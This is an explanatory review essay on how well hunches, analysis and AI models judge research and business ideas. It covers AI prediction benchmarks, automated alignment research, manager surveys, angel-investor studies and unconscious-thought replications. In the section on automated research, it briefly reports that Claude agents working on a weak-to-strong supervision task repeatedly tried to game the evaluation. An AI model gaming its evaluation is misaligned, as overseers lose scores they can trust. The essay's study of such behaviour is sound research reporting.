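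The trained model's judgments also resemble hunches because they come without reasons. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, it scored only 48%. The training examples were GPT-4.1's own reasoning, and Wen and colleagues suspect that much of it was unsound even where it had led to the right answer, so the low score doesn't show that analysis makes judgments worse.

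The comparison with people is weaker evidence than it looks. Twenty-five researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, judged the 45 pairs and spent about nine minutes on each. The majority was right on 22 pairs and the system on 29, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins. The coin-toss figure is above 50% because each person's own vote helps to form the majority.

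A model could also score well because it had already seen the results. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues made sure that at least one idea in every test pair came from after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and limited the search tool to papers from before that date. A judge might also do well on published pairs by always picking the newer idea, because authors usually report that their own new method beats older ones. But the system's accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won. It also held up when Wen and colleagues attached the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas.

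They then had a language model suggest features that might predict which idea wins, such as greater complexity, and checked 289 of them. The system averaged 81% accuracy on pairs where the feature favored the winning idea and 69% where it favored the losing one, so it relied somewhat on such features. One use that Wen and colleagues propose for the system is to reward an idea-generating model when its ideas are rated highly, but a model trained that way might learn to produce ideas that are merely more complicated.

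Unpublished ideas give the strictest test, since no model can have read about them. Wen and colleagues obtained 35 ideas for better ways of prompting language models, about half from AI and half from researchers, that other researchers had already tested. They paired each idea with the existing method it was meant to improve on and dropped the ties. The system correctly predicted which method would do better in 21 of the remaining 33 pairs, or 64%. If that is its true accuracy, the correlation between its predictions and the results is about 0.42, assuming both are normally distributed. Structured job interviews predict job performance about as well. But the confidence interval for the system's accuracy includes 50%, which is what random guessing would achieve.

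A coin toss may also be the wrong comparison. If the existing method won 21 of the 33 contests, always betting against the new idea would also have scored 64%. Wen and colleagues do not report how often the new ideas won.

OpenAI has since built a similar test for biology, called Bio-Probe. It uses 21 experimental results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet made public, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). The model receives the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The test can therefore measure calibration as well as accuracy, but 21 results are too few to measure either precisely. If a model were right on 14 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would be 45% to 83%.

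### Ideas that look better on paper

Asking experts what they think of an idea takes much less work than carrying it out, but their opinion may change once someone has tried it. In a 2024 study led by Chenglei Si, who also worked on the prediction benchmark, experts rated AI-written research ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. For a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

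Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI-written ideas than for the human ones. The AI ideas lost their lead, and on many measures the human ideas moved ahead. A model trained to imitate the first round of ratings would therefore have learned to favour ideas that tended to fall short of those ratings.

De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, expect the same problem in companies. They argue that fluent AI writing raises an idea's score regardless of how good the idea is, and that a model trained on a panel's past decisions reproduces the panel's biases and applies them to far more ideas. They recommend rewriting all ideas in a common format before scoring, as MIT's mentoring service does, and training models on how products performed after launch.

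Later citations are at least an outcome, and they are easy to collect. In late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly at predicting which of 38 papers on improving language models' reasoning would gather citations fastest. All the papers already had at least 20 citations, and this restricted range may have hidden some of the models' skill. Gemini's ranking had a correlation of only about 0.53 with the real one, even when it was given each paper's full introduction and methods section, which often contained hints of the results.

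### Matching researchers' preferences

For many research questions there is no quick result to check. Research on the risks of future AI systems is an example, because the systems do not exist yet. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, therefore tested whether models could predict which proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI, experienced researchers would prefer. They made the answer key in four steps:

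1. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions.
2. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. Four of them worked on each question.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

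Before the discussions, two researchers had the same preference only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among strongly confident judgments. Baig and colleagues estimate 77% agreement for the final 92 pairs. To get this figure, they compared each label with the scores of researchers who had not discussed those proposals with the person who set the label.

The 77% measures agreement, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. This level of agreement also implies that some labels are wrong even by the researchers' own shared standards. If both sides in each comparison made independent errors at the same rate, each was right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would match only about 87% of the labels.

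Based on the researchers' discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. These are disagreements about forecasts, which an experiment could settle. Another 21% came from researchers giving different weights to importance, novelty and ease, which no result could resolve. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal.

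The models, all released between October 2025 and August 2026, scored from about 41% to 60%. The best was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 60% with the most reasoning and 48% with little. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Scores on this test have therefore not risen steadily as AI has improved in general.

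A model that scores below chance may be consistently following a different standard rather than guessing. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the two proposals answered different questions, which, given its overall score, implies that it matched only about a quarter of the 18 labels for proposals that answered the same question. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often chose the better answer anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' scores on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Part of the gap between models and people on this test is thus a failure to apply the researchers' criteria, and that part is weak evidence of whether the models could foresee results.

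*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests AI agents on 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics work. The agents received the records that existed at the time and had to choose the next step. The test then graded each choice on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria drawn from what the lab had decided. In September 2026 the two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so they seem to have trouble noticing what matters.

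The low scores partly reflect the choice of tasks, since Reilly and colleagues made a task harder if a model passed it easily. The lab's own decision may also have been a poor one, in which case an agent that proposed a better experiment would lose marks.

### Comparing next steps with hindsight

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested whether AI models could improve on its own researchers' decisions. For *When AI builds itself*, staff reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. They picked 129 moments when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction. Various models then saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether each proposal was better than the researcher's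 choice.

Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%. All the models were tested on the same moments, so the improvement is some evidence that newer models choose better next steps.

As Anthropic acknowledges, the 64% result doesn't show that the model has better judgment than the researchers, because the researcher had chosen badly in every case. Another researcher might also have won most of the comparisons. The judge also knew where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody had tried the model's proposal, which may have looked better only because its problems were undiscovered.

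### Testing instead of predicting

A researcher with poor foresight can still find good ideas by trying enough of them. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that do this. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, another 2026 model, and tried to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, invented facts and agreement with users' mistaken beliefs.

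Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier results, ranked a few possible training methods and picked one. It then trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score from a separate program and started again. The score combined three to five benchmarks for the fault. Methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

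For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years of experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On average, the agents overtook it after 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the highest of roughly 150 scored methods, so part of it is probably luck in the scoring. The larger number of AI ideas could by itself explain the win, since there were only about four human ideas for each fault. If human and AI ideas were equally good and followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average and the best of four about 1.0. Even if the agents' ideas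 were a full standard deviation worse on average, the best of them would still usually win.

Expert guidance didn't help the agents either. Chen and colleagues started 30 further runs from one human idea each, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. An expert's hunch about where to begin matters little when the agents lose only half an hour on a wrong turn and can recognize it from the next score.

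The agents did use some foresight, since they ranked several methods before each trial and learned from earlier scores, but they needed much less than a funder does. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the computers that trained the models. They paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, carrying out 150 ideas would cost about $2.3 million if each took 103 hours, the average in Si's project. When trials are that expensive, using even a system that is right 64% of the time to choose which ideas to try first could save a good deal of money.

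Even when methods are easy to test, people still have to predict whether one that scores well in a trial will work where it matters. Chen and colleagues found that it often did. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. People had to choose a varied set of benchmarks beforehand, which required judging what each one actually measured.

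An earlier project shows how this forecast can fail. In April 2026, Anthropic asked Claude agents to find ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the winning method didn't produce a statistically significant improvement in Anthropic's own production model. The agents had also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation.

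Developers can run hundreds of trials on small models but only a few on the largest ones, so they still have to predict which results will carry over. Drug companies face a similar problem when they move from cell cultures to patients. Measuring how well the cheap trial predicts the expensive one requires running some expensive trials, including a few on candidates that did badly in the cheap one.

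## Surveys and field studies of managers and investors

Most companies cannot run 150 trials of an idea or train a model on 6,000 earlier ones. Their managers choose ideas using some mixture of data, simple rules and hunches, as do investors in very young firms. Researchers have asked both groups how they decide and how well their choices turned out. Few of these studies check the choices against what happened afterwards, though they are often cited for the claim that a hunch is as good as an analysis.

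### The survey behind the claim

The best-known evidence is a survey that West, Acar and Caruana (2020) reported in *Choosing among alternative new product development projects*. They emailed 780 senior managers in British advertising, digital, publishing and software firms and received 122 usable replies, about one for every five emails that arrived. Four in five respondents were directors or chief executives, and the average age was 49. Acar and West later used the story of Harry Potter to introduce the research to a wider audience.

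Each manager thought of the most recent innovation project they had screened, then rated 13 statements about how they had chosen, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Way of deciding | What the managers chose or did | Average rating | Managers answering 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallying | The option with the most favourable points | 5.1 | 58 |
| Take-the-best | The option they thought would be best | 4.4 | 52 |
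| Analysis | The option that proved best when they analysed the data | 4.3 | 42 |
| Instinct | They followed their instincts | 4.3 | 43 |
| Experience | What the most experienced team member wanted | 3.4 | 24 |
| Majority | What most people wanted | 3.4 | 17 |
| Recognition | The most recognised option | 3.1 | 16 |
| Default | The option most like their usual choice | 2.8 | 14 |
| Hierarchy | What senior managers wanted | 2.7 | 16 |
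| Satisficing | The first option that exceeded their objectives | 2.5 | 11 |
| Fluency | The option they recognised quickest | 2.3 | 7 |
| Equality | They divided resources equally | 1.6 | 5 |
| Defer | They hired a consultant to choose | 1.1 | 0 |

West and colleagues treated a way of deciding as dominant if the manager had answered 6 or 7 for it. They grouped all the ways except instinct and analysis as heuristics. A manager could therefore be high or low on each of instinct, analysis and heuristics, which gives eight possible profiles.

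The managers also rated how confident they were, on a scale up to 100, that they had made the right choice. They used the seven-point scale to rate how much they agreed or disagreed that the decision had taken a lot of time.

| Profile | Managers | Average confidence | Time taken (7 = most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None dominant ("low engagement") | 20 | 72.7 | 2.7 |
| Instinct only | 1 | – | – |
| Analysis only | 3 | – | – |
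| Heuristics only | 33 | 78.7 | 3.1 |
| Instinct and analysis | 0 | – | – |
| Instinct and heuristics | 26 | 84.8 | 2.9 |
| Analysis and heuristics | 23 | 85.3 | 3.8 |
| All three ("full engagement") | 16 | 84.8 | 4.6 |

West and colleagues concluded that managers who used heuristics, alone or with instinct, decided as accurately as those who analysed data, and significantly faster.

They also ran regressions to estimate how strongly each way of deciding was associated with confidence or speed, after adjusting for the other 12 and for the manager's experience. Each extra point of agreement with the instinct statement went with about 1.9 more points of confidence (standardised coefficient 0.25, statistically significant), and each extra point for analysis with about 1.2 more (0.16, not significant). The difference between the two is well within the margin of error. Without the adjustments,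 instinct and analysis had almost the same correlation with confidence, at 0.20 and 0.21.

Managers who relied more on analysis reported slower decisions (the coefficient for speed was −0.27). Relying on instinct did not noticeably speed up decisions (0.05), but choosing the usual kind of option did.

### Confidence in place of accuracy

West and colleagues use "perceived accuracy" to mean the manager's own confidence, and nobody checked how the projects turned out. They defend this by arguing that a project's results depend on many things no one can foresee at the screening stage. Unforeseeable events do affect results, but they add noise to the record of every method, and with enough projects a better method will still have a better record. The follow-up of Canadian inventions dealt with the same noise by tracing more than a thousand ideas to see which reached the market.

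Confidence can stand in for accuracy only if the two go together very closely. Suppose instinct has a correlation of 0.20 with confidence, as it did here, and confidence has a correlation of *c* with real accuracy. The correlation between instinct and real accuracy can then lie anywhere in the range

0.20 × *c* ± √(0.96 × (1 − *c*²))

If *c* is 0.5, this range runs from −0.75 to 0.95. Even if *c* is 0.9, far higher than one would expect from Kahneman's experience of assessing army officers, it runs from −0.25 to 0.61. The survey therefore doesn't show whether instinct makes decisions better, worse or no different.

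The managers were probably too confident as well. Their average confidence was 81 out of 100, in industries such as publishing, where about a third of books make a profit. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a manager can correctly pick the best of several weak ideas. But many of the projects were probably too recent to have shown results, so the managers had little basis for their confidence beyond remembering the decision.

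Even as a measure of confidence, the survey only roughly supports the claim of equal accuracy. Managers who combined instinct with heuristics were half a point less confident than those who combined analysis with heuristics, but with groups of 26 and 23, the true gap could be about eight points in either direction. Managers who used heuristics alone were 6.6 points less confident than those who added analysis, and the true gap could be as large as 14. Finding no significant difference between groups this small is weak evidence that two methods are equal.

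West and colleagues report significant differences in speed only in comparisons with the low-engagement group. A simple test on their published averages suggests that managers who used instinct and heuristics were faster than those who used analysis and heuristics, though the difference is only slightly larger than chance might produce. The difference between managers who used heuristics alone and those who used analysis and heuristics could easily be due to chance.

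Some of the statements also measured the wrong thing. Take-the-best means choosing by a single criterion where possible, but the managers rated the statement that they chose the option they "thought would be best". That describes nearly every sincere choice, including one based on months of analysis. Tallying is also hard to separate from analysis, since a manager who adds up points in favour is comparing options on stated grounds. Tallying and analysis had a correlation of 0.36.

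Managers counted as using heuristics if they gave a 6 or 7 to any one of 11 statements, and 98 of the 122 did so. This broad definition helps explain why almost nobody used instinct or analysis alone. Of the 43 managers who relied heavily on instinct, 42 also scored high on at least one heuristic. The survey therefore cannot be used to compare instinct with analysis, because only one manager used instinct alone and only three used analysis alone.

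West and colleagues asked only one question per topic because, when they piloted eight versions of the questionnaire on 50 managers each, the shortest drew the most replies. But with a single question, nobody can tell how much an answer reflects the manager's method rather than a mood or a habit of agreeing with statements. A manager who tends to tick high numbers will appear to use many methods and to be confident in the result.

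Acar and West's popular article repeats the main numbers but overstates what they show. It first explains that the managers reported whether they *thought* they had decided correctly, but later states that those who used instinct with simple heuristics made decisions that were "just as accurate". Its title, *When an Educated Guess Beats Data Analysis*, goes further, since the survey does not show that managers who guessed were even more confident in their decisions than those who used analysis. The overstatement began in the original paper, whose summary already calls the decisions "as accurate". The paper's conclusion also attributes the best performance partly to managers who trust their instincts "solely", although only one manager did so.

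Acar and West also advise managers with little experience not to rely on intuition. The advice is sensible and fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting a hunch, but it rests on earlier research rather than the survey. The managers surveyed rated their own experience at 5.9 out of 7 on average, so there were few beginners to compare with the rest.

The survey is more useful as a description of how managers decide. Experienced managers in creative firms say they most often count the points in favour, and that they rely about equally on instinct and data. Many also feel just as sure of choices they have not analysed.

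### Whether people know how they decide

Surveys can describe how managers choose only if the managers know how they chose, and a study by Deniz Ucbasaran and two colleagues gives reason to doubt that they do. According to Warwick Business School, the researchers asked 74 technology entrepreneurs in Malta to think aloud while touring an imaginary technology fair and coming up with ideas for new ventures. They then classified what the entrepreneurs said as intuitive or analytical. Whether the entrepreneurs considered themselves intuitive had no relation to how they worked in the exercise.

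The most innovative ideas came from entrepreneurs who had started several ventures in the same industry and who switched quickly between intuition and analysis. The number of ventures mattered more than years in business. This fits the view that a hunch needs repeated practice with similar cases. But nobody turned the ideas into businesses, so the study cannot show whether they would have made money. Ucbasaran also warns that the entrepreneurs might behave differently in real life.

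Experts recorded while they work also appear to mix methods. Karlstad University's *New study on how experts screen ideas* (2020) reports on 2,460 steps that experts at two large technology companies took when evaluating ideas. The experts judged an idea's quality through sudden intuition, systematic analysis and slower attempts to make sense of the idea. If a single evaluation contains all three, a manager who later has to rate "instinct" and "analysis" from 1 to 7 must separate methods that were used together.

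### Evaluators of market-creating ideas

People may also favour different ideas when they rely on hunches than when they rely on analysis. Schweitzer, Röth and Gillier (2020) wrote in *The eye of the beholder* that established firms in crowded markets want to enter new ones, yet often reject ideas that could create a market. They suspected that this paradox is largely due to how evaluators process information.

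In a survey described in The Conversation, researchers asked 138 people who evaluate ideas at European electronics and machinery companies how far they relied on instinct or on close study of the details. The evaluators had nine years' experience on average. They also reported how formal their company's procedures were and what made them consider an idea worth pursuing, such as whether it met current customers' stated needs or served a market that did not yet exist.

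Evaluators with a rational style tended to look for ideas that built on the company's existing strengths. Those with an intuitive style paid more attention to new markets, but this tendency was weaker in companies with highly formal procedures. The researchers therefore recommend that intuitive evaluators first draw up a shortlist without fixed criteria, and that a mixed panel then judge it against formal criteria.

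The result measures which ideas evaluators prefer, not how accurately they judge them. An evaluator who likes ideas for markets that do not yet exist will back more of the few that succeed and more of the many that fail. The researchers would need to track what happened to the ideas to know whether intuitive evaluators are better at finding the successes. The Maltese study also gives a reason to doubt that people who call themselves intuitive judge ideas that way. They may like novelty and call themselves intuitive for that reason.

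The advice may still be sound for a company that rejects every unusual idea at the first stage, because such a company never learns whether any would have worked. A company could try the two-stage method cheaply by letting a few intuitive evaluators rescue some ideas that the formal procedure rejected.

### Angel investors and very large successes

*Angel investors* are wealthy people who invest their own money in young firms, often before there is a product or any sales. They have little to analyse, and the few figures in a business plan are mostly hopeful guesses. In a 2015 paper, Laura Huang and Jone Pearce reported three studies of what angels mean by "gut feel" and whether it works. They summarise the studies in *Gut feeling plays an important role in early-stage investors' decisions* (LSE Business Review, 2016).

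The angels looked at ventures that wanted between $250,000 and $2 million, and each angel typically invested $10,000 to $20,000. They expected to lose money on most investments and looked for the rare one that would return at least ten times their money. One angel wanted "something so ridiculous it could actually work". They combined a feeling about the entrepreneur with a formal assessment of the product and market, and when the two disagreed, they usually followed the feeling.

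In the third study, Huang and Pearce showed a separate group of experienced angel investors videos of pitches from three leading American technology competitions and asked whether they would invest. The angels' gut feelings about the entrepreneurs predicted which ventures, four years later, had been acquired, gone public or returned ten times the original investment.

Huang told Knowledge at Wharton that gut feeling helped angels to identify exceptional investments, but not to tell investments that would make money from those that would not. This surprised the researchers. Skewed outcomes can explain how both are true, even though exceptional investments also make money. Suppose 40 of 100 ventures make money and five of those are enormous successes. An angel who backs 20 at random will on average pick eight that make money, including one of the five. Another angel, who picks three of the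 five by gut feeling but does no better than chance with the rest, will pick about nine that make money. The success rate rises only from 40% to 46%, which would be hard to notice in 20 investments, but the number of enormous successes triples.

This is much stronger evidence than the survey of creative firms, because Huang and Pearce compared judgments with what happened to the ventures. The angels in the third study only watched videos, so their money and advice could not have made their predictions come true. The researchers chose the pitches, so no angel could pick only the cases that suited their intuition.

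The evidence is still limited, because three competitions can have produced only a small number of very large successes, and a few lucky matches would change the result. Acquisition is also a loose measure of success, since another company may buy a failing start-up cheaply for its staff or patents.

The result also seems to conflict with Jang and Kaplan's records from a Chicago investment firm, in which a strong product predicted raising large sums and a strong team did not. The two may be compatible, because ventures that reach a leading competition probably all have a promising product, so the founders account for more of the remaining differences. The Chicago firm also rated teams deliberately, and an angel investor's feeling about a founder may be based on different cues.

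Pearce and Huang argue that angels can follow their feelings more freely than other investors because they do not have to justify their decisions to anyone. Huang points out that "gut feel" may also hide prejudice, for example against founders who do not look like earlier successful ones. An investor who backs only familiar types of founder will never see results that contradict the hunch. Huang rejects the conclusion that investors should simply follow their gut, and advises first-time investors to consult all the information they can get, since they do not yet know how good their intuition is.

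### Prediction against control

Some angel investors try to rely less on predicting the future. In *Prediction and control under uncertainty* (2009), Wiltbank, Read and colleagues compared angels who emphasize prediction with those who emphasize control, meaning that they try to shape the market with the means they have, as in effectuation.

They surveyed members of 12 American angel groups and an online investors' network, and analysed the replies of 121 angels who had made 1,038 investments. By then 414 of these investments had ended in a sale, a closure or some other exit. The angels lost money on 64% of the exits, and 20% were "home runs", with an annual rate of return above 100%.

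Wiltbank and colleagues measured each angel's style with a scenario about an engineer who has invented a headset that moves a computer's pointer by following the user's head and eyes. The angels imagined running the business and rated possible next steps. Six of these concerned prediction, such as studying experts' forecasts of the market, and eight concerned control, such as asking people they knew for support. Angels could score high on both.

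Wiltbank and colleagues had five hypotheses, of which the data supported two:

| Expected result | Finding |
|---|---|
| Control goes with smaller investments | No clear link |
| Prediction goes with larger investments | Supported; about twice as large for angels above the average |
| Control goes with fewer losing exits | Supported |
| Prediction goes with more losing exits | No clear link |
| Prediction goes with more home runs | No clear link |

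Angels had an average of 2.4 losing exits, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on control had about 0.7 fewer. Control had no significant link with large successes, so Wiltbank and colleagues concluded that angels who emphasize control fail less often without giving up those successes.

Angels who scored higher on control may have had fewer losing exits only because fewer of their investments had ended. The analysis adjusted for how many investments each angel had made, but not for how many had ended, and about 60% of the investments were still running. An angel whose companies survive longer, or who invested in them later, will have fewer losing exits so far even if the eventual share of losses is the same. Such an angel should also have fewer home runs so far, and the estimates are consistent with this. A control score one standard deviation higher was associated with 28%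 fewer losing exits and 21% fewer home runs, though the home-run estimate is too uncertain to show either a reduction or no effect.

Wiltbank and colleagues were surprised to find that angel investors who concentrated on the youngest companies had fewer losing exits, though such companies are usually the riskiest. The same problem may explain this result, as perhaps more of these angels' investments had yet to end.

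The angels' results may also have shaped their style, rather than the reverse, because they answered the questions about the headset after seeing how their investments turned out. Someone who has lost money repeatedly may be less willing to agree that "your actions can create a future you value", which was one of the control answers. The angels also reported their own exits, and the analysis of outcomes covered only 70 angels.

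The distinction between prediction and control is separate from the one between analysis and hunches, since an angel can forecast a market by instinct or use careful research to shape one. The study's nearest measure of analysis is the number of hours an angel spent investigating a company before investing. Angels who investigated for longer had somewhat more home runs and somewhat more losses, although neither link was statistically clear. Investigation may give angels the confidence to take bigger risks, or they may investigate most when a deal is both risky and potentially very profitable.

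### Who replies and who is left

In 1931, Washington Platt and R. A. Baker reported one of the earliest surveys of hunches in scientific research. They sent questionnaires to 1,450 scientists and received 232 replies, according to the magazine International Photographer (1935). Of those who replied, 33% had experienced hunches in their work frequently, 50% occasionally and 17% never. These figures may not represent all 1,450, because people who answer questions about hunches may differ from those who don't.

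Only 16% of the scientists replied, so this result doesn't show that five in six scientists have hunches. The true share could be anywhere from 13%, if none of the others ever had hunches, to 97%, if all of them did. Scientists who had a good story about a hunch were probably more likely to fill in the form.

Baker used "hunch" to mean a unifying idea that helps to solve a problem, which is different from a feeling about which of several finished proposals to fund. A chemist can get most ideas from hunches and still be a poor judge of which will work, as we would expect from Campbell's theory of blind variation.

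Surveys of investors also tend to miss those who lost too much money and stopped investing. Suppose 1,000 angels each make ten investments at random, and each investment has a 5% chance of a very large success. About 400 of the angels will have at least one. If the other 600 stop investing, every remaining angel will have picked a big winner, and many will credit their instincts. Angels who really did have good instincts would give the same explanation, so a survey can't distinguish them from the lucky ones. Huang and Pearce's video study avoids this problem, because angels who had only been lucky in the past would have done no better than chance on the new pitches.

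Survivorship bias matters less for managers in creative firms, who seldom lose their own money. A more serious problem is that experienced managers choose when to use intuition. They may trust a hunch when a decision resembles many they have made before, and turn to analysis when it is unfamiliar. Comparing the two methods then means comparing easy decisions with hard ones. In the invented example below, analysis does better on both kinds of decision, but intuition has the better overall record.

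| | Familiar decisions | Unfamiliar decisions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition | 64 of 80 right (80%) | 8 of 20 right (40%) | 72% |
| Analysis | 17 of 20 right (85%) | 40 of 80 right (50%) | 57% |

The bias could also go in the opposite direction. If managers use analysis when they have good data and intuition when nobody could know the answer, intuition will look worse than it is. Asking about experience, as West and colleagues did, does not solve this, because the problem comes from differences between decisions, and the same person may face both kinds in a week.

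In a better field study, evaluators would write down a quick score for every idea before seeing any analysis. Researchers would then record the analysis as a second score and follow as many of the ideas as they could, including those the evaluators rejected. With both scores for every idea, the comparison would not depend on which method evaluators preferred for which decisions.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose hunches have a correlation of 0.2 with success and analysis has one of 0.3, as in the earlier example of the publisher, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. Researchers would need about 1,000 ideas with known results to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between hunches and analysis, assuming the data follow bell curves. A large company could collect that many over several years, but an angel investor who makes eight investments would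 have too few to find out which method worked better.

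## Experiments on intuition, analysis and the two combined

When managers choose when to trust a hunch, their good results may come from the hunches or from having used them on easier decisions. Experimenters avoid this problem by telling people which method to use. In a 2015 paper, the management researchers Katrin Eling, Fred Langerak and Abbie Griffin reported an experiment of this kind with 50 product developers. Those who combined intuition with analysis judged new product ideas better and faster than those who used only one of the two.

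### Mixing methods within one decision

Each developer studied four invented product ideas with 12 attributes each. For the next three minutes, some developers thought carefully about the ideas, while others did an unrelated task that was meant to leave the matter to their intuition. They all then rated the ideas, some by reasoning and some by following their intuition. This gives four combinations:

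| First three minutes | Final rating | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Careful thought | Reasoned | Analysis only |
| Distraction | Intuitive | Intuition only |
| Careful thought | Intuitive | Mixed |
| Distraction | Reasoned | Mixed |

Combining intuition and analysis raised the quality of the ratings (regression coefficient 1.08) and sped up decisions. The order of the two methods affected speed but not quality.

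"Quality" here meant how well a developer's ratings separated ideas the experimenters had designed to be better from those designed to be worse. No customers saw the products, so a developer who rightly sensed that buyers would hate a feature the experimenters considered good would have scored lower. Jetter and Albar's invented projects had the same weakness.

The sample was also small, with 50 people, or about 12 per combination if they were spread evenly. An experiment comparing 25 people who mix methods with 25 who do not has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology. When an experiment this small finds an effect, the estimated effect is usually too large.

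The three minutes of distraction raise a more serious doubt, because Eling and colleagues took this method from research on unconscious thought that later experiments have undermined.

### Unconscious thought and its replication

The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis introduced the method in his 2004 paper *Think different*. He argued that conscious thought can handle only a little information at a time, so people who deliberate about a complex choice choose badly. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren (2006) developed this into *unconscious thought theory*. According to the theory, people continue to work on a problem unconsciously while their attention is elsewhere, and can weigh far more information this way than by deliberating.

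In *On Making the Right Choice* (*Science*, 2006), Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues advised people to think consciously about simple purchases, such as towels or oven mitts, but to leave complex ones, such as houses or cars, to unconscious thought. In *The best of both worlds* (2011), Nordgren, Bos and Dijksterhuis later argued for combining the two. Conscious thought can apply strict rules, such as a limit on the rent, and unconscious thought can integrate many attributes.

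The standard experiment has three steps:

1. Participants see 48 short statements, 12 about each of four cars, such as that one of them has good mileage. The best car has the most good features.
2. For about three minutes, one group thinks about the cars and another does a word puzzle.
3. Everyone picks a car.

In six experiments by supporters of the theory, 62% of the participants who had done a puzzle picked the best option, compared with 31% of those who had deliberated. Random guessing among four options would give 25%. Other laboratories often failed to find the effect. Supporters replied that it appeared only under certain conditions, such as when the experimenters grouped the information by option and used a word-search puzzle as the distraction.

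In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) ran a replication that met all the conditions on the supporters' list. Each of 399 students chose once between four cars and once between four apartments, deliberating before one choice and doing a puzzle before the other. They picked the best option 58% of the time after deliberating and 62% after the puzzle, a difference that chance could easily produce. For each student's first choice alone, the figures were 56% and 55%. The results are consistent with an advantage of up to about 11 percentage points for distraction, but not with the 31 points in the earlier experiments.

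Nieuwenstein and colleagues also collected 61 published comparisons, including their own. Of these, 45 found no significant difference, 12 favoured distraction and four favoured deliberation. Significant benefits of distraction appeared only in small studies, where luck has the most influence. On average, distraction improved choices by 0.15 standard deviations. But small studies with the opposite result seemed to be missing, probably because journals rejected them or researchers never submitted them. After a standard statistical correction for the missing studies, the average benefit fell to 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.14.

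The correction assumes that a complete set of studies would be symmetrical around the true effect, which may not be true. The large replication doesn't depend on this assumption and points to the same conclusion. In medicine, *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) found that unconscious thought didn't significantly improve the decisions of either experts or novices. Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022) reports that researchers have gradually published less on the theory since 2011 but cited it increasingly often.

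The replication does not show that careful thought is useless. Students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average. Nieuwenstein and colleagues think most people had already made up their minds while reading, so neither the puzzle nor the extra time changed much. The students also saw each statement for 2.5 seconds and could not look at it again, whereas a manager can reread a written proposal, check a figure or call a customer.

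### What remains of the mixing result

If distraction does nothing, Eling and colleagues' four groups differed in how much deliberate thought they gave the ideas. The intuition-only group had no period of deliberate thought, the analysis-only group had two, and both mixed groups had one. The experiment may therefore have shown that some deliberation is better than none and that more of it doesn't help. That would be useful to know, but it would provide little evidence about intuition.

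The final instruction may also have mattered, and people may rate ideas better when they approach them in two different ways. Many managers in the survey of creative firms say they already do this. But an experiment in which 50 people each rated four invented ideas cannot settle the question, and research on unconscious thought shows how easily researchers can get a dozen significant results for an effect that probably does not exist. The mathematics of combining forecasts provides stronger support for mixing intuition and analysis.

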